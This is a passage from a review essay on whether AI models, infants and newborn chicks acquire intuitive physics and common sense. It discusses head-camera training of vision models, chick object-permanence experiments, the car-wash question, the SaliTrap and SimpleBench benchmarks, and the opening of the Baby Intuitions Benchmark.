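The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%. It reached 31.3% on real-world scenes, but no model exceeded 5.3% on simulated ones. Strict marking may partly explain the scores below chance, since a video with an unclear outcome counted as wrong. But in a further test without this problem, the researchers moved the object in equal steps, only one of which crossed the tipping point. The video models changed their predictions about as often on the steps that didn't affect the outcome as on the one that did.

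Poor graphics explain only a small part of this, because the best model could usually draw the correct outcome when the researchers described it in words. It did so for both frames in 73.7% of pairs.

Both kinds of system have encouraged the claim that a network that learns to predict enough video will also learn physics. These tests bear on that claim, although they don't test object permanence and the generators differ from V-JEPA in design. Much of the time a box on a table is either well supported or obviously falling, so a model can predict most videos well without learning where the tipping point is.

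A general multimodal model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did better on the same frames when it answered in text. It changed its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and only 15% of those that did not. The first frame therefore contains enough information, and a network trained largely on data can extract at least some of it. But this network may have learned about balance and falling from people's writing instead of by watching.

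## Models trained on what one child or one chick has seen

V-JEPA learned largely from instructional clips that adults had made for other adults. Someone picked each subject, pointed the camera at it and cut out the dull parts. If such a model succeeds, a nativist can reply that infants don't learn from footage selected and edited in this way. A fairer test is to train a model on a young learner's own experience, much as BabyLM limits a language model to the number of words a child hears. If the model then acquires an ability that nativists call innate, they can no longer say that the experience was too poor to teach it.

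The closest thing to a record of a child's experience is video from a small head-mounted camera. The SAYCam collection holds 472 hours from three children, known as S, A and Y, who wore the camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. BabyView is newer and larger, with 868 hours from 34 children aged from about five months to five years. At ten waking hours a day, 868 hours is about three months of one child's life.

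Even so, the recordings leave out most of a child's experience. A model trained on them can't touch anything or choose where to look, and it sees only a small sample of the child's days. However, it can go through the same footage many times. On balance the model is at a disadvantage compared with the child, so its successes are more informative than its failures.

### Words from one child's recordings

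Early work with SAYCam, such as *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), used only the pictures. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, added the speech. They used 61 hours of recordings from one child, made between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and asked how many word meanings a fairly generic network could learn from them. One part of the network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the words spoken at the time. The network learns by association, giving similar lists to pictures and words that occur together.

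The network learned the words for many things in the child's daily life and could match some of them to examples it had not seen. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that nobody had trained a model to learn words from a single child's experience before. Mao notes in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics that the network had more trouble in unfamiliar scenes. It also received the speech as written text, so it did not have to pick words out of a stream of sound, which is a large part of what an infant has to learn.

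Vong and his co-authors showed that simple association can achieve more than many people had assumed. But a child who learns the word "ball" may already know that a ball is a single solid thing that moves as a whole. Spelke attributes this earlier knowledge to core systems.

### Predicting a frame from a few patches

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on BabyView to see whether it could learn about objects from head-camera video alone. Their Zero-shot World Model, or ZWM, learns from pairs of frames taken 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. Each frame consists of 1,024 small square patches. The network receives all of the earlier frame but only 10% of the patches from the later one, chosen at random, and has to produce the whole later frame:

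f̂₂ = Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂)

Here f₁ is the earlier frame, f₂ is the later frame, Ψ is the network and f̂₂ is its prediction. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared difference between f̂₂ and f₂.

The uneven split forces the network to separate appearance from motion. About a hundred scattered patches are too few to show what a mug looks like, so the network must take the mug's appearance from the earlier frame. That frame does not show where the mug is about to go, so the network must work out the movement from the patches. When the researchers instead hid 45% of each frame, leaving the same total amount visible, the model did much worse on their tests.

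The researchers find out what the trained network has learned by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions. To follow a point, they paint a white dot on it in the earlier frame and have the network predict the later frame with and without the dot. The point has moved to wherever the two predictions differ most. To estimate depth, they do the same with two pictures taken at the same instant from slightly different positions, like the views from two eyes, because near things shift more between the pictures than distant things.

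The procedure for finding objects is a kind of imaginary nudge. Suppose the picture shows a mug on a table:

1. The researchers copy one patch of the mug and place it about 30 pixels to the right in the later frame, which is otherwise blank apart from its corners. They leave the corners unchanged to indicate that the camera has not moved.
2. The network fills in the rest. In the videos it learned from, the parts of a mug moved together while the table stayed put, so it predicts a picture in which the whole mug has shifted.
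3. The researchers measure which pixels have moved between the original picture and the prediction. Those pixels are the mug.
4. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

"Zero-shot" in the model's name means that it receives no examples of these tasks and no labels.

### How well it did

In the depth test, the model had to pick which of two points was farther away. It was right more than 90% of the time, matching several systems designed to judge depth from one picture. Only a system trained on labelled pairs did better.

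Aw and colleagues tested how well the model picked out objects in 547 photographs. They divided the area shared by the model's region and the correct region by the total area the two covered. The smaller of two versions of the model scored about 0.50. BabyView-trained models did about as well as a standard program trained on a large hand-labelled collection, and slightly worse than SAM 2, which learned from far more human labelling.

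The physics test consisted of 100 pairs of pictures in which a hand acts on one or two objects on a table. The model saw the starting picture and the hand's final position, then predicted the outcome. For example, it had to predict that an object moves as a whole when the hand moves part of it, that an object falls when its support is removed, and that a pushed object pushes the one next to it but doesn't move a separate one. The model scored close to 100% in almost every category. However, a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture, so a rough guess at the movement could pass. No children took any of these tests. The researchers compared the model with specialised vision systems instead, assuming that people would find the tasks easy.

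They then trained a version on recordings from just one child, 132 hours made when the child was between 9 and 30 months old, or about thirteen days of waking life. It did about as well on most tasks. So did a version that went through the child's recordings only once, roughly in the order they were made. Training this way is closer to how a child learns, but it is also harder, because networks that learn in sequence often lose what they learned earlier.

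The model cannot keep track of something that has gone out of sight, because it works with two frames and has no memory. The researchers left object permanence out of their physics test because a failure there might reflect poor memory rather than a poor grasp of physics. The model can often tell that a point has gone behind something, but that does not mean it represents the point as still there. It also tends to predict a blur when more than one outcome is possible.

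### What the model started with

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". They say the innate parts of the model are its architecture, its learning algorithm and the short programs that extract motion, depth and objects from its predictions. The network learns everything else. They suggest that these programs are compact enough for genes to specify, so evolution could have wired them into the brain, though a child might also learn them.

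The architecture and the learning algorithm are plainly machinery, and fairly general, although the uneven split between frames suits a world of things that move without changing much. The program for finding objects is harder to classify. The network learned from video that the parts of a mug move together, but the program supplied the rule that whatever moves together counts as one object. This rule is close to a principle that Spelke attributes to infants. It doesn't specify what any object looks like, but it does contain a minimal idea of what an object is.

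One comparison gives some sense of how much these programs contribute. The researchers replaced them with a plainer method, which matches patches whose internal representations are similar. The smaller model's depth score fell from 94.2% to 87.2%, and its overlap score for objects fell from 0.50 to 0.42. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from what the network learned. (The plainer method isn't free of built-in instructions either, as Aw and colleagues point out, because someone still has to say what to match and how.)

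The result shows that a learner can pick up a good deal about solid objects from one child's viewpoint without a detailed stock of innate concepts. This counts against nativists who think infants need such a stock. It gives little support to empiricists who reject all domain-specific structure, because the best results required some.

### Why V-JEPA failed on similar recordings

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2, where it scored 50%, no better than guessing. They concluded that a child's visual data is not enough for current architectures, and suggested that models may also need information about the child's own movements.

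The result is weaker evidence against the child's data than it first appears, because the comparison models also scored close to chance. V-JEPA 2, which had learned from 1.73 million hours of video, scored 52%. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional clips scored 54%, and a model that learned from SAYCam by reconstructing pixels scored 53%. The test therefore can't show that one kind of video teaches more physics than another.

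The version of ZWM trained on one child had less than a third as much footage as Su's model, so the amount of footage can't explain why ZWM succeeded. But the tests are very different. IntPhys 2 requires a model to remember things that have gone out of sight, whereas the ZWM test requires it to predict what happens next to things in plain view. A model could do well on the ZWM test without being able to pass IntPhys 2.

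The learning method matters too. Aw and colleagues also trained V-JEPA 2 on BabyView and ran it on their own physics test. The standard version, trained on internet video, scored nearly 100% on most categories, but the version trained on children's recordings did not. So V-JEPA seems to learn poorly from shaky, cluttered, repetitive video, while ZWM can learn from it. Su's result is best explained by this weakness in V-JEPA and by a very hard test. We don't yet know whether any network can learn object permanence from a child's recordings.

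### Chicks that have never seen anything hidden

Researchers cannot rule out early learning in babies by raising them in a room where nothing ever passes behind anything else. *Origins of Knowledge* explains that newly hatched chicks offer a way round this problem. They can walk almost at once, and they *imprint*, which means they become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see and follow it. If it disappears, they look for it.

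Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, let chicks imprint on an object and then removed it from view. The chicks faced two screens that differed in slant, height or width, so that only one could be hiding the object. They consistently chose that screen. The rotating screen was meant to detect much the same knowledge in infants.

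Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, controlled the chicks' experience more strictly. They hatched eight chicks in darkness and kept each alone in a chamber with two display walls. For four days, the only object each chick saw was a red shape that moved around a virtual room and was never hidden. Then two virtual screens rose from the floor, and the shape went behind one of them for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the shape during the first minute, and the preference weakened in the second.

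A chick could pass this test just by going to where it last saw the shape. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the shape and carried it off to one side, so the chick had to use the screen's movement to find the shape. Seven of the eight chicks still succeeded.

Another eight chicks spent their first four days watching the shape go behind one of two screens and come back into view. For four of them it always reappeared from behind the screen it had gone behind, and for the other four it always reappeared from behind the opposite one, as though it had teleported. In the test, all eight searched where the shape had gone in. A learner that only absorbed the regularities in its data should have learned the teleporting rule, because the shape followed it every time over thousands of viewings. This group had no version with a sliding screen, so the "last seen" explanation is harder to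 rule out here. Sixteen chicks are not many, although each completed well over a thousand trials on average.

These results come about as close as any to showing that a creature expects hidden things to persist without having seen them do so, but they don't show that experience is irrelevant. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped from place to place did poorly on object permanence, so chicks seem to need to see something move smoothly, even if nothing ever hides it. Object recognition depends on experience in a different way. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a single virtual object learned to recognise objects that had surfaces, but not line drawings of the same objects.

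### Learning before hatching

The expectation might still come from an unusual kind of learning. Before birth or hatching, bursts of activity sweep across the retina without any light reaching it. These *retinal waves* are bounded patches that hold together and move along continuous paths, much as objects do. Wood and colleagues suggest that the waves prepare the brain to see a world of lasting objects. They also suggest that a critical period may then fix the expectation, which would explain why the teleporting shape had no effect.

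Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested part of this idea in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*. They trained networks on up to 160,000 simulated images of retinal waves, using settings derived from recordings of chicks. The networks learned to represent images similarly if they occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other. Before training, the networks showed none of the organisation of a newborn visual system. Afterwards, their early layers responded to edges, while their later layers responded more to shape than to colour and drew on larger areas of the image.

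Pandey and co-authors call this support for empiricism, because a general learner acquired the structure from data. But the data come from the animal's own body, before it has seen any objects. A nativist can fairly reply that an animal whose genes provide both the training data and the learner has innate machinery for vision. The experiment also did not test object permanence, and learning edges and shapes does not show that the networks would search behind a screen for a hidden object.

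### Networks with a chick's view of the world

An earlier experiment gave networks the same visual surroundings as newly hatched chicks. In the original study, each chick spent a week with one virtual object that turned through only 60 degrees, and then recognised it from 11 new viewpoint ranges. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), the same team rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and trained networks on 80,000 images from a virtual camera moving through it. The networks, which had no built-in knowledge of objects or space, recognised the object about as well as the chicks or better.

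The networks needed some help that the chicks did not get. To get answers from them, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images of both test objects. In the main test, these images came from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, but the networks still did about as well as the chicks when the labels came from only one. The amount of experience is also hard to compare. At ten images a second, the networks' 80,000 images amount to little more than two hours, but the networks went through them 100 times. The researchers estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day.

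Machines compare less favourably with chicks when they have to act for themselves. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), artificial agents were trained in copies of the chicks' chambers and had to approach the object they recognised. They developed rudimentary imprinting but were much worse than the chicks at recognition. Their abilities also varied widely even though their architectures were identical, whereas most of the chicks developed the same ability. Part of what a chick starts with may therefore be a way of using what it sees to guide its actions.

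These experiments concern recognition, much of which a general learner can acquire from a chick's surroundings. They don't address the chicks' search for hidden objects, which is the stronger evidence for nativism.

### Watching and doing

Su's suggestion that models need to act has a history in psychology going back at least to Piaget. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this idea in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, using Qwen3-VL, a model that takes in pictures and text. They expected a model that learned by trial and error to gain more general knowledge than one trained on correct answers.

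The model received pictures of towers of two to four coloured cubes with one cube out of place. Depending on the task, it had to classify the tower as stable or unstable, output how far to slide the top cube back to the centre, or move a cube lying on the floor beside the tower. In one version of the last task the cube only had to move sideways, and in the other it had to end up on top.

In the trial-and-error condition, the model gave 16 answers to each picture. A program scored them, and training made the better ones more likely. For the tasks that involved moving a cube to build a stable tower, the reward for a stable result was

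R = 20 · e^(−d²)

where d is the distance from the ideal position. A perfect move therefore earned 20 points, while a move that left the tower unstable earned zero or less. In the other condition, the model learned to reproduce ideal answers. Both kinds of training lasted 10,000 steps.

The table gives some of the scores on new pictures. The maximum score is 1 for judging stability, where guessing would score 0.5, and 20 for the other tasks.

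| Trained on | Tested on | Trial and error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | The same task | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Centring the top cube | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Centring the top cube | Judging stability | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Centring the top cube | Moving the floor cube sideways | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Putting the floor cube on top | The same task | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Putting the floor cube on top | Moving the floor cube sideways | 5.4 | 19.3 |

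Both methods taught the model the task it was trained on almost perfectly, but little else. A model that had mastered centring the top cube failed completely at moving the floor cube sideways, which is nearly the same problem with larger distances. Trial and error transferred better than the other method to judging stability but worse to the simplified floor task, partly because the model kept giving two numbers when the task required one. On photographs of real wooden towers, the models trained to judge stability were right about 60% of the time, below the human average.

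Some results suggested more general learning. An older Qwen model that had practised centring cubes was later quicker than an untrained copy to learn to judge stability. When the researchers taught that model two tasks in succession by trial and error, it retained both, but when they trained it on correct answers, it lost the earlier one.

Interaction may still teach something about physics. The model looked at a still picture, gave a number and received a score. It never saw a tower fall, which is surely the part a toddler learns from. To address this, another version showed the model the results of two moves before it made its own, though it had not chosen those two moves itself. The model learned that task well too, but it could not then do the version with a single picture. Training also adjusted only a small set of added parameters in fairly small models, so the result is weak evidence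 about a system that learns by acting from the start.

The results with chicks suggest that handling things is not always necessary. Chiandetti and Vallortigara kept some of their chicks from touching or pecking the object before the test, and they still chose the screen that could be hiding it.

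## The car wash question and physical common sense in text models

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traces the question to this post, which drew more than 900 comments when it reached Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The physics is simple. A car stays where it is until something moves it, and newly hatched chicks seem to expect much the same of a shape behind a screen.

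Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a larger test by Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Opper then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 never were. Of the 530 answers in these repeated trials, 106 (20%) were correct.

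The models that answered wrongly gave much the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Some of the right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar model at first chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that one should walk.

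### What people answered

Many readers objected that people would fail too, so Opper had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options and no further context. Of these, 71.5% chose to drive.

That leaves 28.5% who chose to walk, and almost all of them must have known that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Some probably weren't paying attention, and others presumably saw a short distance and answered before they thought about the car. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a person lacks the relevant knowledge, and the same is true for a model.

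Most models also did worse than people, but the gap is smaller than the one between the models and a perfect score. Wunderlich writes that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but by his own scores they beat 46, and the other seven did better than the average person. The human and model percentages aren't quite comparable, however. Each person answered once, so 71.5% is the share of people who got it right, whereas GPT-5 answered ten times and got seven right, which shows how much one model's answers vary. If most of the people who chose driving would do so every time, a typical person is more reliable than GPT-5 was.

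The question may be unfair because it doesn't state where the car is. If the car were already at the car wash, walking would be correct, and one model's advice to walk there and then drive the car through the wash would make sense. The wording also suggests that both options are possible, since people don't normally ask which of two things to do when only one would work. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky asks what such puzzles are meant to achieve if the aim is to get a wrong answer, adding that "you can make a person do that."

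Jo's experiments give some idea of how much the missing information matters. In each of several conditions, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times about a car wash 100 metres away. Given only the question, the model never chose driving. When the prompt added that the user was at home and her Honda was parked in the driveway, it chose driving six times. The ambiguity may therefore account for some of the failures, but 14 of the 20 answers were still wrong without it.

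### The frame problem and Winograd schemas

The difficulty is much older than language models. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the *frame problem*, which arises for programs that reason in formal logic. A programmer can write a rule for what an action changes, for example that walking to a shop puts the walker at the shop. But this rule doesn't imply that the car is still in the driveway. The programmer would have to add that walking does not move the car, and do the same for the countless other things that walking does not change.

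Philosophers later used the name for the broader problem of how a reasoner finds the few facts that matter to a decision without going through everything it knows. Jo presents the car wash question as a modern example. Anyone who asks it could consider the weather, the price of petrol and the state of their shoes, yet most people think of the car at once. The broader problem still arises for language models, although the original doesn't arise in the same form because nobody writes logical rules for them.

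The best-known test of this kind of understanding is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque and his colleagues proposed in the early 2010s and named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A typical item is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", followed by the question of what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the two versions differ by only one word, the designers hoped that a program could not answer correctly without knowing something about containers.

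By 2019 language models were getting about 90% of these items right, partly because some contained clues in their wording. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program can pick the roof from word associations alone. WinoGrande, a much larger set, used software to remove items like this. The best models of the time scored at most 79% on it, compared with 94% for people.

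Later models also come close to human scores on most of the older common-sense benchmarks, according to *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), which offers 100 new questions in 20 categories. One asks whether, when the internet connection is down, to google the solution or call the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions of the car wash type were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%.

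BrainBench is weak evidence about how machines compare with people, because no people took it. On three of the questions no model was ever right. Those may be the most revealing questions in the set, or they may be badly worded, and without human answers there is no way to tell. Each category also has only five questions. (Tang reports ten runs per question, but the published totals of 300 answers per model imply three.)

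### Asking the question in pairs

The car wash question has no twin with the opposite answer, the feature that made Winograd schemas attractive. A model may choose "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to choose the more cautious option whatever the circumstances. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that asking about someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish these explanations. A model that takes account of whether the car is needed will now choose "walk", while one with a general preference for driving will not.

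They built 100 pairs of this kind. In each pair, a small edit removes a hidden constraint and reverses the right answer, as when a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers fixed the pairs before they showed them to any model. They then calculated

S = p(constraint applies) − p(constraint removed)

where each p is the probability of choosing the option that the constraint calls for. A model that always responds correctly has an S of 1. A model that ignores the constraint has an S of 0, even if it always picks the cautious option and so gets every question of the ordinary kind right.

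Here are the results for four of the ten models:

| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have had a perfect score on a test made only of questions like the car wash question. The pairs show that it also applied constraints that weren't there in 18% of trials. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. But the best model was about as selective as the human judges, though the human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the pairs on which people agreed. So the strongest models were not far behind people on most everyday constraints.

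In a broader set of 500 prompts, Li and colleagues found that 14 models averaged 61.5% on questions of the car wash type, where the hidden constraint is that something has to be present at the destination. Their averages for other kinds of constraint, such as a shop that doesn't offer the service, were between 82% and 93%.

They also looked more closely at seven models whose internal probabilities are open to inspection. They asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded

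s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is above zero when the model favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the sensible answer really does depend on the distance. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, s would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, the car wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve in all seven models, only lower. Six of the models favoured walking over short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

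The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash question right at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was so slight, even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, that a small push towards driving was enough.

The need for the car did affect these models' answers. On average, it lowered the odds of "walk" against "drive" at least sevenfold, though some of that may come from the word "car" itself, which tends to occur near "drive" and which a question about coffee has no reason to contain. A person who realizes that walking would leave the car behind will choose to drive, but in these models the short distance usually outweighed the need for the car.

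### SaliTrap

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, took the idea further with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 tasks that cannot work, hidden among details that invite calculation. There are four kinds of trap:

- A tool lacks a property that the job requires, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water.
- The surroundings prevent the tool from working, as when someone tries to use a lighter 50 metres under water.
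- The plan reverses cause and effect or requires an impossible body. For example, someone buys umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- The person offers a substitute that the rules don't allow, such as paying a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park.

In one item, a worker has to move 300 kilograms of sand using a funnel that is open at both ends. The prompt gives the distance, the maximum load, the worker's stride and the price per trip, and asks for the number of trips and the total cost. To pass, a model must point out that the sand would run out of the funnel, and must not go on to calculate the trips and cost.

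Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. Another language model graded the answers.

These rates don't estimate how often the models would fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose items that made models fail. They tried each candidate item on one of four models and kept those that produced a failure and read naturally enough. If the model answered a natural-sounding item correctly, they had the item rewritten to make the trap harder to notice. All four models were also among the 12 evaluated on the finished test. Wu and colleagues say that SaliTrap exposes weaknesses and does not measure how common they are.

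DeepSeek V4 Pro's results show how much the choice of items matters. It was the most selective model on Li's pairs, level with people, but it avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap. No people took SaliTrap, so we don't know how they would do. A tired reader might well fall for the funnel question too and start dividing 300 by 8.

The marking is also strict. In 44% of cases, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but went on with the task, which counted as a failure. Sometimes that is a bad answer, but the marking instructions could also fail a helpful one, such as explaining that the funnel won't hold sand and adding that a bucket of the same capacity would take 38 trips.

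SaliTrap items contain six numbers on average, and models fell for the trap more often on items with more numbers. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the numbers prompt models to calculate. But the researchers did not add numbers to otherwise identical questions, so items with more numbers may also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with better controls. They wrote three versions of each of 19 scenarios, with a strong, medium or weak form of the same misleading cue. Average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

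### Lacking knowledge or failing to use it

A model that recommends the funnel may lack the knowledge that sand runs through it, or it may have that knowledge and fail to use it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge but salient details suppress it, so they attribute the failure to elicitation rather than competence.

The paper's main evidence comes from retesting four models on tasks they had failed. In one condition, the models saw no story or numbers, only a question about the fact behind the trap, such as whether a funnel can carry sand. They correctly rejected the idea in 90% to 97% of cases.

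This experiment can't support such a general conclusion. The researchers asked a second question only when the model's first answer had pointed out the problem before going along with the request, so they were testing for knowledge the model had already shown. They didn't ask again when the model carried out the task without objection, which is where its knowledge is in doubt. Those cases made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and 60% of DeepSeek-R1's. The second question was also much easier, because it named the relevant fact and asked whether it was possible. The researchers included no matching questions about things that were possible, so a model that always answered "impossible" would have had a perfect score.

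Their other experiment is more convincing. They ran two models on all of SaliTrap with an instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions suited the task. The share of answers with no objection fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43% to 5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The instruction contains nothing about funnels or sand, so a model that identified the right problem had to supply the fact itself. Both models still fell into many of the traps, but the share they avoided rose from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

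A reminder like this may also make a model suspicious of tasks that are perfectly possible, which SaliTrap can't show because it includes no such tasks. Li and colleagues checked for this with their pairs. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions where a constraint applied, but did not improve its ability to tell those questions from ones where the constraint was absent. Only one of their 12 planned comparisons showed a real improvement. Some of the benefit that Wu and colleagues found is therefore probably due to caution. But caution alone would not lead a model to explain what is wrong with a funnel, so the models must often have had the knowledge already.

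Results from Jo's prompts, which contain no warning, support the same conclusion. In one prompt, Jo instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result before making a recommendation. With this instruction, the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 answers, up from zero. In all 17, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it had described the task as getting the person there. The instruction only made the model write down the purpose of the trip before answering, without giving it any new facts.

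The order turned out to matter. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), reports that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 100 times out of 100 with the same short prompt. When the four steps were part of a much longer prompt from an interview-coaching product, it was right in none of 20 tries with one user profile and in six of 20 with another. The long prompt encouraged the model to begin with its conclusion. One answer recommended walking and then explained, correctly, that the car had to be at the car wash. A language model writes its text in order, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. Both studies used one question and one family of models, and neither tested whether the four steps would also lead the model to recommend driving when the errand doesn't require the car, such as buying a gift card.

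Wu and colleagues are therefore probably right that the models have much of the knowledge. But the failure is not minor, because common sense includes thinking of the right fact without being asked about it, which is what the broader frame problem is about. If a builder agrees, when asked, that sand runs through a funnel, but still tries to carry sand across the yard in one, the builder is lacking in common sense.

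The pattern of errors also fits writers' habit of leaving out the obvious. People often write that a short trip is better on foot but rarely that you have to take the car to the car wash, so a learner that depends on text will encounter the misleading rule far more often than the fact that overrides it.

If Spelke is right, the roughly 2,850 people who chose to walk have all had a system for objects since infancy, but it did not help them with a question put in words. This is a problem for any nativist who says that a creature with core knowledge of objects would keep track of the car automatically.

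### Rising scores

SimpleBench gives the longest record of how persistent such failures are. It has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. In a published example, someone drops ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes, and the question includes enough numbers to work out how many went in. The correct answer for the number of whole cubes left is zero, because they melt. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers the whole set five times, and each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%.

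The scores up to 2025 come from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. A newsletter by Doroshenko recorded the score for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives the leaderboard as of 8 September.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 17.8% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 62.4% |
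| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 86.6% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |

GPT-6 Astra Pro, from OpenAI, was just behind Fable 5.1 at 86.5%. The introduction on SimpleBench's site still lists 81.9% as the best score and ranks people above the models. Which of the two ranks higher matters little, because the human score is so rough. Nine people answered 25 questions each, and a sample of 225 answers has a margin of error of about five points either way. It is safer to say that the best models now do about as well as a small group of ordinary people, whereas two years earlier a leading model did hardly better than chance.

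Part of the rise seems to come from models that work through a problem before they answer. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, in May 2026, the blogger chorrocks put a reworded car wash question to the consumer versions of many models, once in each setting. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 were right with thinking on and wrong with it off, while GPT-5.4 was wrong both ways. Claude Opus 4.7 was right when it could decide how much to think. Of the 51 runs, 21 failed outright. But on BrainBench, extended thinking added only about three points, and it lowered scores in some categories.

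These results predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6, and a repeat with newer models would be hard to interpret. Danilevsky says the question no longer works as a challenge because it is all over Reddit and "it's been learned". A model trained since February 2026 probably had many explanations of why one should drive in its training data, so it can give the right answer without working it out. The SimpleBench scores are harder to explain this way, because its makers have published only a small sample of the questions. Developers may still have trained their models on other trick questions, which would teach them to look for a catch. Li's pairs were designed to detect that habit, since a model that always looks for a catch will also recommend driving to buy the gift card.

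## What infants and machines expect of agents: the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

In the cases so far, infants and machines took different tests, so any comparison had to assume that the tests measured the same ability. For example, nobody showed V-JEPA the rotating screen or gave children the tests on which ZWM did well. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark avoids this problem by showing infants and neural networks the same short animations. Researchers then compared how strongly each reacted to the same endings.

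The animations show agents, which are things that act to reach a goal, whether people or cartoon shapes. Expectations about agents are part of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute goals, knowledge and beliefs to others and use them to predict what others will do. The benchmark covers goals but not beliefs.

In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) adapted experiments that psychologists had run with infants. In one, by Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear, even though the movement was familiar. They seemed to have understood that the goal was the ball.

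In the benchmark, plain coloured shapes without eyes or limbs move around a grid, which the viewer sees from above. Its tasks test six expectations:

- An agent's goal is an object, not a place.
- A goal belongs to an individual, so a newcomer need not want what the familiar agent wants.
- If barriers make an agent's usual object unreachable, it may go to another one.
- An agent takes an efficient path to its goal.
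- An agent that has made pointless detours may or may not keep making them.
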